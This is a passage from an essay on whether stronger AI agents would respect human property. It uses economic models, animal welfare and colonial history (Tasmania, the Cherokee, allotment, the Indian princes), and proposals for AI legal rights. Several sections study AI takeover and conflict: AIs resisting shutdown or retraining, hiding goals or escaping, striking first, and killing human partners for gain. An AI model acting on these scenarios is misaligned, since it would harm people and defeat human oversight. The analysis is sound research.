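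It also describes the world Barnett fears, in which wages fall below subsistence. If a person's work is worth less than the food, land and energy she uses, there is nothing left to tax. Olson gives the early example of hunter-gatherers, who had little reason to keep slaves because captives produced too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding.

Thompson defends his assumption in a footnote with comparative advantage, arguing that the AI would leave the zinc to people because its processing power could be worth more in interstellar engineering. But the AI's cheapest alternative to a human miner is probably a simple machine that can only mine, not a superintelligent computer. He also leaves out the cost of keeping the miner alive, and working horses stopped being worth keeping because of their upkeep. His argument would be stronger while chips and robots were so scarce that the AI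 had a better use for every one of them.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, like Drago and Laine, sees the same danger when humans remain in control of AI. Feudal lords protected their peasants partly because they depended on them for food, but an elite with robots could grow its own. Carvalho imagines a rich family converting its car factory to make robots that farm its land and do its housework, so that the family hardly needs to trade. He presents this as a worst case, not the most likely outcome.

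Even an AI that needed human workers might take everything the translator owns. It would leave people income only where this encouraged them to produce more, and she no longer works. The AI could tax away all the rent from the land under her flat without losing any output, because the land will be there whether or not she is paid for it. Taking her shares might discourage other people from saving, but that would matter only if the AI needed their savings. Olson's reasoning therefore suggests that useful workers would keep part of their pay, but it gives people who live off their property much less reason to expect to keep it.

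Olson recalls reading about a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy on the grounds that a king owns the country and will fix its problems, as a house owner fixes faulty wiring. But an owner who has reason to maintain a house may still evict the tenant.

### Slavery and accidental harm

Thompson thinks the same self-interest would restrain an AI that enslaved people. The AI would give them food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract from them over time, and it would avoid torture that reduced their output.

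Human slave-owners had this incentive too, and it often failed to protect the people they enslaved. On many Caribbean sugar plantations in the eighteenth century, deaths outnumbered births, and owners bought newly captured Africans to replace the dead. Planters also whipped people to make them work harder. Self-interest discourages only unprofitable cruelty, and it gives an owner no reason to feed a person too old to work.

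Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people, though it might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to stop, an idea he takes from the economist Ronald Coase. If the pollution costs people 100 and the AI could avoid it at a cost of 10, any payment between those amounts would leave both better off.

This would work only if people had something the AI wanted and could not simply take. A self-sufficient AI would have no use for their labour. It might accept land or electricity, but if it were far stronger than people, it could seize these resources and keep polluting.

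### An AI that cannot trust its helpers

An AI that would gain by taking everything must first become strong enough to do it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans argues that a paperclip-making AI might choose not to become that strong. He uses a "jungle" model, in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. The AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on specialised helper AIs, and that to gain power it needs a helper whose goal is power. Such a helper would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources too. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches the helper on.

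It would still use a helper that researched better ways to make paperclips, because a helper without power could not rob it. The research helper would not switch on a power-seeking AI either, because that AI would rob it too. All these AIs would remain too weak to steal and would have to trade for what they wanted.

Gans doubts that an AI could avoid the problem by giving the helper exactly the right goal, because a helper unsure whether it had finished its work might keep gathering power when it was supposed to switch itself off. He accepts that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself directly, without creating a separate helper, and keep its original goal. In *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), a column about this research, he concludes that the greater risk is a human who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

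In a LessWrong discussion of the column, also titled *AI and the paperclip problem*, one reader objected that an AI could copy its own goal into a helper much more easily than people can turn their values into code. Another replied that an AI's goal might not be in a separate piece of code that it could reuse. That seems right for today's AI systems, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. But an AI could copy all of those numbers, and its goal with them. The way OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face is weak evidence that copies of one model would not treat each other as rivals.

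The AI might also switch on a helper it didn't trust. Suppose it can make a million paperclips in its factory on its own, 10^15 if a helper seizes the world's resources and stays loyal, or none if the helper betrays it. An AI that wanted the highest average number of paperclips would switch on the helper if the chance of loyalty exceeded one in a billion. Gans's argument therefore works best for cautious AIs that cannot copy themselves or pass on their goals reliably.

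Gans also concludes that an AI limited to voluntary trade cannot make people worse off. This is reasonable for those who trade with it, but the AI could still outbid everyone else for land.

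## How the strong have treated the property of animals and of colonised peoples

An AI that could outbid everyone for land, or take it by force, would have roughly the power over people that people have long had over other animals. The commenter who set out the pessimistic argument under *The Problem* relied on this comparison. But animals differ from people in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference explains how people treat them. Colonised peoples are a closer match for humans facing stronger AI agents, because they could talk, trade and sign treaties with those who wanted their land.

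### What people have taken from animals

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That is almost 11 for every person alive, and most were chickens. The total leaves out fish, which the UN counts by weight. It also leaves out the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

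Changes in total weight show how far people and their livestock have displaced other mammals. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the weight of wild mammals has more than halved.

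Livestock and pets now make up 59% of mammal biomass, humans 36% and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs alone weigh as much as all wild land mammals. The wild mammal figures are uncertain because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species, but an error of a few percentage points would still leave wild mammals with a much smaller share than livestock or humans.

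Wild animals have also lost much of their land. Since the last ice age, people have cleared a third of the world's forests and two-thirds of its wild grasslands, according to the World Economic Forum (2022). *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (Our World in Data, 2024) reports that a thousand years ago people farmed less than 4% of the land that is free of ice and desert. They now farm about half of it, and use more than three-quarters of that farmland for livestock. *Historical and projected future range sizes of the world's mammals* (Beyer and Manica, 2020) mapped the habitats of 16,919 species of mammals, birds and amphibians, and estimated that they had lost an average of 18% of their natural range.

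The animals possessed this land but never had a property right to it, because nobody recognised or enforced one. Possible explanations are that animals cannot effectively fight back, that most do no work people want, that they cannot make agreements, that they do not respect people's lives or belongings in return, and that most people do not care much about them. Humans would share some of these disadvantages in relation to AI agents but could still speak and keep promises, so whether their property would be safer than the animals' land may depend on which explanation is right.

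### Weak animals and useful animals

Weakness alone cannot explain why animals own nothing, since a newborn baby is just as weak and can still own a house. Strong animals have not done much better than weak ones. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, was large and dangerous, but people hunted it and took over its habitat until the last one died in Poland in 1627.

A commenter on *The Problem* argued that the police protect weak people but not pigs because the law does not treat pigs as owners. The first commenter accepted this but asked why people would ever change the law. People have selfish reasons to maintain a police force that protects them from one another but no such reason to protect pigs, so pigs depend on people caring about them. This seems right, and it means an owner's weakness matters mainly when nobody stronger has a reason to help.

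Doing useful work has not made animals into owners either. Oxen ploughed fields for thousands of years and received feed and shelter but never a share of the harvest, and the horses that engines replaced had no claim on the farm. People did breed and feed some species in large numbers because they were useful, and cattle now account for 38% of all mammal biomass.

### Why people do not trade with ants

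People who doubt that AI agents would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that the usual explanation for this is wrong. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops and carrying glue to cracks in walls. People cannot get this work by force, because killing the ants or taking their food would not get it done.

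Katja Grace estimates what it might cost to hire ants to clean a floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace allows $5 a day in case the ants wanted more than subsistence. A colony of meat ants might strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks, which is about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than 50 grams. So the ants could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States. These are rough guesses, but the difference is large enough that errors might not matter.

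Grace concludes that trade fails because people cannot make requests of the ants or promise them anything in return. If ants could understand that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI agents can already talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply to them. Grace doubts that it would matter even if they had ideas that humans could never grasp, since a trade as simple as the one with the honey requires very few shared ideas.

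This is a good argument that a much more capable party can sometimes have a reason to trade, but a weaker argument that it would respect property. The ants have a service to sell, which people cannot seize, whereas the translator has a flat and some shares. An AI agent that wanted the land under her flat could take it without her cooperation, just as people can take a forest without asking the ants that live there. She might be able to sell a promise to leave peacefully, but only for less than it would cost to remove her.

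Grace also accepts that AI systems may eventually do everything that people can do, whereas ants still have abilities that people lack. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, and suggests that AI systems might have reason to trade with ants for longer than with people. She also addresses the objection that being unable to communicate could be just one way of being useless, so the treatment of ants would still show what happens to the useless. She replies that even an unskilled creature can offer something if it can communicate, such as getting out of the way.

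### The case of the pig

Pigs are a harder case for Grace's explanation because people want their meat. They can learn fairly difficult tasks. In a study published in 2021, the animal scientists Candace Croney and Sarah Boysen taught four pigs to move a cursor on a screen with a joystick. Suppose a pig could also talk and sign a contract. If a selfish farmer makes $30 profit on each pig and can raise two a year in the same space, the pig would have to do work worth at least $60 a year more than its upkeep for the farmer to spare it. A pig that found truffles might manage this easily. The farmer would still slaughter a pig that could do nothing useful, unless hearing it talk made the farmer feel differently about killing it.

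Filan objected to the argument that AI agents would respect human property for fear of having their own taken next. He suggested to Assadi that animals such as pigs seem to understand being killed well enough to resist it, yet people don't grant them even the basic right not to be killed. Assadi replied that animals don't respect that right themselves. Feral hogs and cattle sometimes kill people, and he thinks chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs.

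Daniel Filan answered that the fear of being next does not depend on whether pigs respect anyone's rights. If that fear restrained people, they would already be sparing pigs in the hope that future AI systems will spare humans, and hardly anyone does.

Assadi replied that most people have never thought about how AI systems might one day treat them, while AI agents will know from the start that more capable ones are on the way. He also thought that more people might be vegetarian if animals had a working rule against killing. Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have certainly thought about such systems. Assadi said he would consider becoming vegetarian again.

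Filan's argument is stronger. A person who eats pork today may doubt that future AI systems will care how anyone treated pigs, and AI agents could doubt that their successors will care how they treated humans. The lack of reciprocity is not a convincing explanation for why people don't respect animals' property either, since people also take the habitat of sloths, which hardly ever hurt anyone, and babies own property for years before they can respect anyone else's.

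Assadi points out that people raise pigs because they are unusually good to eat, whereas an AI agent would have little use for human bodies. He considers it silly to argue that AI systems would kill people for the matter in their bodies, since most of the matter people control is elsewhere. Filan replies that people need some of that other matter to live. Wild animals are therefore a more relevant comparison than pigs, because they often die when people want the land they live on, even if nobody wants to kill them.

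### Protection without bargaining power

Affection best explains why people treat dogs better than pigs. Dogs cannot resist people any better than pigs can, and they do not understand contracts. Assadi estimates that a dog can learn 50 to 100 words, far too few for business. Few pet dogs work now. But most owners feed their dogs and pay their vet's bills, and in many countries farming dogs for meat would cause outrage. South Korea, where people did farm them, passed a law in 2024 to end the trade by 2027.

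Dogs do not own anything. In 2007 the American hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in a trust for her Maltese, Trouble. A human trustee managed the money and a human carer spent it. A judge later cut the trust to $2 million, and what was left when Trouble died went to Helmsley's charitable foundation. Trouble lived very well, but had no say in these decisions and could not have appealed the judge's ruling.

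Some farm animals have also gained from people's concern. In 2018 nearly 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The pigs could offer nothing in return, and many voters could expect to pay more for bacon. The law gives a sow at least 24 square feet of space, but her piglets still go to slaughter at about six months old.

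Governments have also protected a great deal of wild land. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* compares the ranges of about 480 mammal species in 1970 and 2015. The number of species with no protected land fell from 42 to 14, but over the same period the species lost an average of 32% of their original range, both inside and outside protected areas. They might have lost more without the protection, but it did not stop the decline.

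Legal protection for animals can end quickly when the people who granted it change their minds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the habitat of the snail darter, a small fish protected under the Endangered Species Act. Congress exempted the dam from the Act the following year, and the fish lost that habitat when the river became a reservoir. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they survived.

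Humans would have the equivalent of this sympathy if AI agents cared about people, which depends on alignment. Assadi thinks AI systems will probably love humans at first, as people love dogs, and gives Anthropic's Claude as an example. Filan answered that Claude's fondness for people is weak evidence about Grok or Gemini. Assadi agreed that this was a fair point about future AI systems in general, but said it is already technically possible to make an AI that cares about people. Neither wanted to rely on AI systems caring about people.

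### Proposals to let wild animals own land

Some scholars want to protect animals by giving them property rights. The philosopher John Hadley argues that wild animals should have a property right in their territory, because they depend on it to meet their basic needs. The boundaries would depend on where the animals live and feed. Human guardians would represent the animals, and a landowner who wanted to clear a wood would first have to negotiate with the guardian. The landowner would keep the title, and the animals' right would be one part of the bundle of rights in the land.

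Karen Bradshaw, a law professor at Arizona State University, goes further in the book *Wildlife as Property Owners* (2020). She notes that many animals mark and defend territories, and proposes that they own land through trusts. A human trustee would manage the land for all the animals in an ecosystem, so nobody would need to divide it among individual animals. Trusts for pets and children already exist, so the law would need less change than one might expect.

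These proposals would give animals more than most welfare laws do. A developer would have to deal with someone with a legal duty to the animals, and a trust with its own income could pay for lawyers. But people would still appoint the trustees, staff the courts and write the statutes, so Congress could abolish the trusts as easily as it exempted the dam.

In 2014 New Zealand's parliament did something similar for a forest. It made Te Urewera, a former national park, a legal person that owns its land and acts through a board. This was part of a settlement with the Tūhoe, a Māori people who regard the forest as their homeland and had campaigned for its return for generations. The forest gained its legal status because the Tūhoe cared about it and could bargain.

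### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had much simpler tools than the Europeans who arrived around 1800. Assadi largely concedes this case to the pessimists and writes that negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with.

British colonists settled in Tasmania in 1803. Estimates of its Aboriginal population at that time range from 3,000 to 15,000. There were few colonists for the first two decades, but then sheep farmers spread quickly across the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. By 1830 there were more than 20,000 colonists and about a million sheep. In the war that followed, colonists killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people, and Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists. In 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive out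 the remaining Aboriginal people, but the men captured only two.

The war ended largely through negotiation, contrary to Assadi's account. George Augustus Robinson, a builder working for the colonial government, travelled the island with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the survivors to leave. About 200 went to Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them, and only 47 were still alive there in 1847. In 1846, some of them had petitioned Queen Victoria, protesting that they had given up their country by agreement and had not been prisoners. Several historians believe Robinson promised them they could eventually go home. The Tasmanians could make an agreement but had no way to enforce it.

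British law did not help Aboriginal Australians, because it treated Australia as land that belonged to nobody, a doctrine known as *terra nullius*. In 1835 a Tasmanian sheep farmer named John Batman signed a treaty with Aboriginal leaders for land around what is now Melbourne. The governor of New South Wales declared it void because he considered the land the Crown's to grant. Australia's High Court overturned *terra nullius* only in the Mabo case of 1992, as Startup Daily recounts.

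The Tasmanians' descendants survive. Many trace their families to women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands, often because the hunters had abducted them. But their ancestors lost almost all their land within about thirty years.

### The Cherokee

The Cherokee had much longer to adapt. They signed their first treaty with the United States in 1785, and by the late 1820s they had a written language, a newspaper and a constitution modelled partly on the American one. Many farmed like their white neighbours, and the richest owned plantations worked by enslaved people.

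Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which he expected to need far less land than hunting, and then to give up the land they no longer needed. In the interview, Assadi described this as a partly coerced sale, in which the government would offer ploughs and training in exchange for most of the land and then recognise the borders of what remained. He considers the policy economically rational but unjust. The Cherokee had largely met its terms when Jackson became president in 1829 and abandoned it.

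By then prospectors had found gold on Cherokee land, and Georgia had begun to apply its own laws there, which barred Cherokee people from testifying against white people in court. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its white citizens by lottery, and Jackson did nothing to stop it.

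In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed a treaty that exchanged the Cherokee homeland for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. Over 15,000 Cherokee signed a protest, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee who remained, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps or on the journey west.

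Assadi blames removal on racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out. Assadi also argues that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other Native peoples learned that the United States did not keep its promises, which made later negotiations harder and wars more costly. This argument has some merit. The Seminole in Florida, for example, fought removal from 1835 to 1842, and a few hundred of them never left. The United States spent at least $30 million on the war and lost about 1,500 soldiers.

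But the settlers who took the land profited greatly and did not bear most of these costs. White investors do not seem to have feared for their own titles, as the government sold a record 20 million acres of public land in 1836. This case should worry those who expect AI agents to fear that their own property would be taken next. Even if removal was bad for the United States as a whole, it happened because the people who gained from it had political power. Assadi said that the government should have policed the settlers, but Filan answered that it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president.

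### How individual title sped the loss of land

Assadi's remedy for AI is to bring everyone into one system of property. The United States tried something similar with Native Americans under the General Allotment Act of 1887. Most reservation land belonged to a tribe as a whole. The Act let the president divide it into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and sell the rest to settlers. On a 500,000-acre reservation with 1,000 families, for example, the families would receive 160,000 acres and the other 340,000 would be for sale.

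Many supporters of the Act called themselves friends of the Indian and sincerely believed private ownership would make Native Americans secure and prosperous. But in 1880, some members of a House committee had warned that the real aim of an earlier allotment bill was to open the land to settlers.

The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and the state could not tax it. In 1906 Congress allowed officials to end the trust early for anyone they judged competent, and they later did so for many people who had not asked for it. These owners then had full title and had to pay tax on the land. Some sold because they needed money or because a buyer cheated them, and others lost their land when they could not pay the tax. While the tribe had owned the land, no individual could sell part of it and no county could seize it for unpaid tax.

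In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, that Congress could override treaties with Native peoples without their consent. Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress stopped the policy of allotting tribal land to individuals. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were land that tribes had ceded or that the government had declared surplus. Another 27 million had belonged to individuals, about two-thirds of all the land allotted to them.

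In New Zealand, a court set up in the 1860s turned land that Māori held in common into titles that individuals could sell. Māori owned about 80% of the North Island in 1860 and roughly a quarter by 1910, although war and confiscation also contributed to the loss.

The translator already has individual title, and she is more used to taxes and contracts than many Native owners were. But the Act harmed those owners mainly by making their land easy to sell, tax and seize. Giving a weaker group the right to own things within the same property system also gives everyone else more legal ways to take them.

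### The Indian princes

Assadi's main counterexample is India, where some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. But in the decade before 1857, the East India Company, which then governed much of India for Britain, annexed several states. It took some because their rulers had died without natural heirs, and it annexed the rich kingdom of Awadh for alleged misgovernment.

Several dispossessed rulers joined the Indian rebellion of 1857, while other rulers, including Hyderabad's, stayed loyal and helped the British to survive. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to honour the princes' treaties and to annex no more land. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 550 princely states remained, covering about two-fifths of India. The ruler of Hyderabad was then one of the richest people in the world.

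Keeping the princes cost Britain little, and it needed local rulers to collect taxes and keep order because it had only about 1,000 senior civil servants for a population of over 300 million. Assadi gives similar examples. He told Filan that the Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family nobles because this made Mexico easier to run. He also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead. In each case the conquerors, like a ruler who taxes his subjects, gained more by leaving people in place than by removing them.

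The princes lost most of their power once the government no longer needed them. Soon after independence, India absorbed nearly all the princely states by agreement, and in 1948 it sent its army into Hyderabad. In return for these agreements, the new constitution guaranteed the former rulers tax-free pensions. In 1971 parliament amended the constitution to abolish the pensions. The princes were by then rentiers whom the state did not need, and few voters objected. However, many kept palaces and other private property, and some turned their palaces into hotels.

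### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases on the features that writers on AI and property mention most often. Several entries are matters of judgement, and historians might fill them in differently.

| Case | Shared legal system | Useful labour | Power to resist | Speed of contact | Sympathy of the stronger side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm pigs | No | No, but valuable bodies | Almost none | Very slow | Weak | Own nothing, killed for food |
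| Pet dogs | No | A little | Almost none | Very slow | Strong | Own nothing, but mostly live well |
| Tasmanians | No | Little | Some, for a few years | Fast | Weak | Lost nearly all their land |
| Cherokee | Partly | Little | Little by the 1830s | Slow | Divided | Lost their homeland, received land elsewhere |
| Native Americans under allotment | Yes, on unequal terms | Little | Very little | Slow | Considerable, but misguided | Lost about two-thirds of their land |
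| Indian princes | Partly, through treaties | Great, as rulers | Considerable in 1857 | Slow | Mixed | Kept their states until about 1948 |

Usefulness and the ability to resist best explain the outcomes of the human cases. Only the princes did work that the stronger side badly needed, and only they could seriously threaten it, so we can't tell from this one case which mattered more. Resistance sometimes helped people who were of no use to the government, such as the Seminole who stayed in Florida, but the Māori case shows that even a strong army might only delay the loss of land.

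Sympathy has made the most difference for animals, since it is the main reason people treat dogs better than pigs. It protected colonised peoples less reliably. Nearly half of the US House of Representatives voted against removing the Cherokee, but they were removed anyway. Later, reformers who called themselves "Friends of the Indian" helped to pass a law under which Native Americans lost most of their land.

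A shared legal system did not protect the Cherokee or the owners of allotted land. However, they had to obey the law while having little or no part in electing the legislatures that changed it, and the Cherokee could not testify against the settlers who took their farms. These cases therefore do not show what would happen to a weaker group that had an equal say in making the law, as human citizens have today.

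Slow contact did not guarantee good treatment either. The Cherokee had traded with British colonists, and later with Americans, for more than a century before the United States forced them off their land. Still, the Tasmanians, whose contact was the most sudden, suffered the greatest losses, which fits Assadi's view that a sudden encounter is especially dangerous.

The table leaves out what the stronger side wanted the land for, a feature that fits all four human cases. In Tasmania and the United States, settlers wanted to farm the land themselves, so the people living there were in the way. In India, the British mostly wanted taxes and trade, which required the inhabitants to stay and work. An AI economy that needed land for data centres and robot factories would resemble the settlers more than the British in India.

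These cases are too few to settle much. If each of the five features were simply present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and the four human cases can cover at most four of them. Two of the cases also come from the same country and influenced each other. Assadi and his critics chose examples that supported their arguments, so the cases are not a fair sample of what conquerors usually did.

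Assadi concludes from this history that conquerors rarely take everything. If humans and AI systems fight, he expects people to keep something, though less than they were supposed to have, perhaps like the Cherokee. This offers limited reassurance, since many Cherokee died. Filan thinks that taking some of a weaker group's property has been common and sometimes rational. The essay *On owning galaxies* is more sceptical. It describes property rights as fragile and says a superintelligent AI would have no obligation to respect them.

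Filan also expects the gap between AI agents and people to eventually become as large as the gap between the British and the Tasmanians. Assadi agreed, but said that by then AI agents and people would have shared a system of property for a very long time. For comparison, the United States removed the Cherokee 53 years after first signing a treaty with them.

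## Proposals to make human property secure

The Cherokee had treaties with a government that could gain by breaking them. To protect humans from a similar risk, several writers want AI agents to gain more by respecting human property than by taking it. Their best-known proposal is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Other writers propose stopping independent AI agents from arising, building AI systems that care about people or obey the law, or spreading the ownership of AI more widely.

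### A game in which both sides strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, make the most detailed case for giving AI systems these rights. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, plan ahead, and only partly share their owners' goals.

Today an AI system with its own goals belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. Shutdown or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to see people in general as opponents, because the police and courts would take the company's side.

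Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are invented:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The same is true for humans, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not change their choice, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

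If the law gave AIs only a right not to be harmed, a company could no longer delete an AI or change its goals, but could still make it work all day. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under this rule gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a war, so it prefers to obey, and with these figures the right is enough to prevent war.

A small change in the figures would remove that peace. The 1,500 and 3,500 are shares of the 5,000 that humans would have gained from a one-sided attack. If such an attack gained them only 3,999, no split would satisfy both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. The promise is also hard to believe, because whatever the right gives the AIs comes out of what humans would otherwise get, so humans would be tempted to withdraw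 the right. If they expected the AIs to grow stronger, they might attack first.

### How small trades could keep the peace

An ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma too, since a buyer who already has the goods gains by not paying. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 from an honest trade, while a cheat gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep their word.

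A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which a company provides computing time and an AI designs a vaccine. The two sides could keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each would have earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. For this to work, AIs must be able to keep what they earn and sue anyone who damages them or their property.

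The calculation overstates the incentive to keep the peace. It sets an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if the attacker lost everything it had earned by trading. A successful attacker would probably keep those earnings and compare the 5,000 with what it could earn from future trades. If it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades, it would gain by attacking, however many it had already made.

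The calculation also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth d times as much as the one before, all future trades together are worth

3 / (1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI's annual discount factor would have to be above about 0.80, which a fairly impatient AI could meet. With one trade a week, the annual factor would have to be above about 0.97. Frequent trade therefore makes peace much easier to keep.

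Even if both sides gain more from trade than from war, a side that expects an attack is better off striking first. If trade is worth 5,100 to each side, a side does better by attacking when it thinks the other is more than about 9% likely to attack. If trade is worth 20,000, that threshold rises to 94%.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights while AIs are still weak. Humans could make weak AIs work for nothing, so paying them would be a convincing sign of good faith. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights might be hard to withdraw later, but expect that people would unite to withdraw them if AIs attempted something terrible.

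### If people have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails if humans have nothing AIs want. AIs might buy land or computers from people for a while, but once they had bought what they needed, they would keep trading only if human work was worth something to them.

Salib and Goldstein's answer is comparative advantage. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is better than people at every task. If computer chips are scarce, it might still pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling a robot would use chips it could use to find primes. Like Noah Smith's argument, this one fails if energy is the scarce resource. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by developing fusion reactors. They also suggest laws to stop AIs from improving at tasks that people still do better, though people would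 then go without cheaper AI services in those fields.

The proposal is weakest here because a simple machine might do the work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, as with the zinc miners. AI rights would then stop protecting people at about the time they came to depend on their property.

The prospect of losing resources in a war might protect people for longer. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect to get 40% on average, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than that. But if AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy only 1%, they would accept a peaceful split only if humans kept no more than 1%.

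Salib and Goldstein suggest deterring war by making it more damaging, for example with a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked. People could manage without those chips much more easily than AIs could. However, the AIs might disable the system first, and people would have to make sure it never went off by accident.

### Three other arguments for AI rights

Assadi's main argument, that AI agents would not rob humans for fear of being robbed next, does not require people to have anything to sell. He adds that AI rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training an AI that has a right to keep its wages. The company recovers the money only if the AI chooses to pay it back, and Assadi argues that only an aligned AI would do so.

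This incentive could be real, but it might produce AIs loyal to their makers and indifferent to the translator. An AI could also repay the company for selfish reasons, perhaps to get more computing time. And companies might stop building such systems, or move to a country where they could still own them. Assadi's idea would therefore work only if most of the countries that develop advanced AI adopted similar laws.

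Patel wants to bring AI systems into existing markets and institutions while people still own the computers, factories and power stations. He expects firms that lease these things from people to outgrow any AI that operates independently, as long as human laws are not too burdensome. Otherwise, the fastest growth might move to a country with low taxes and no monitoring of AI. He also wants people to keep their contracts with AI systems and not mistreat them. He writes that if Peru wanted a deal with China, it would offer rewards for keeping the agreement and penalties for breaking it, rather than try to make Xi Jinping love Peru.

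One reader replied that AIs would not need to leave, because they could go to court to challenge the taxes that supported people. Patel also points out that the American government still governs Apple, a company far larger than any the country's founders could have imagined. A critic answered that the government depends on people because they still do most of the work, and that it would no longer depend on them in the situation Patel describes. Patel's proposal therefore seems most useful for the early years.

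Matthew Barnett expects some AI agents to have goals of their own well before any of them could take over the world. Agents that people can shut down for revealing such goals have a reason to hide them or escape, and they would have less reason to do either if they could earn money and spend it openly. Barnett thinks people would lose little by giving this freedom to AIs that turned out to be aligned, because those AIs could give their wages away. He would still keep some controls on AI systems and choose their rights carefully.

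A critic objected that an AI will want to break the law wherever people set its limits. An AI that wants paperclips can make more of them if it may own a factory, and perhaps even more if it secretly releases a virus that kills its human business partners. Suppose the killing would double the AI's wealth, but the AI has a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 1.2 times what it had, so it would go ahead.

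Barnett replied that people with very different values mostly live together peacefully because crime rarely benefits the criminal. The critic thinks Barnett underestimates how much most people want to fit in, which AIs might not want. Both points seem partly right. Owning property gives an AI something to lose, but the threat of losing that property deters crime only if people or other AIs can catch offenders often enough.

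### What AI owners would own, and whether they would vote

AIs that could own property would also save and invest, and the human share of wealth would fall, perhaps to almost nothing. People might still be richer than today, but the AIs could spend their wealth on weapons, political influence or improvements to themselves. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but they think giving AIs rights would make things worse only if an AI used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer had reason to trade with people.

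To prevent this, they would forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight. AIs would have to report how they used their computing power, and would have no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. Fines would depend on how much power an AI could have gained by breaking a rule, since the violation itself might harm nobody. These rules would make the proposal safer, but AIs that owned most of the economy might be able to get them repealed.

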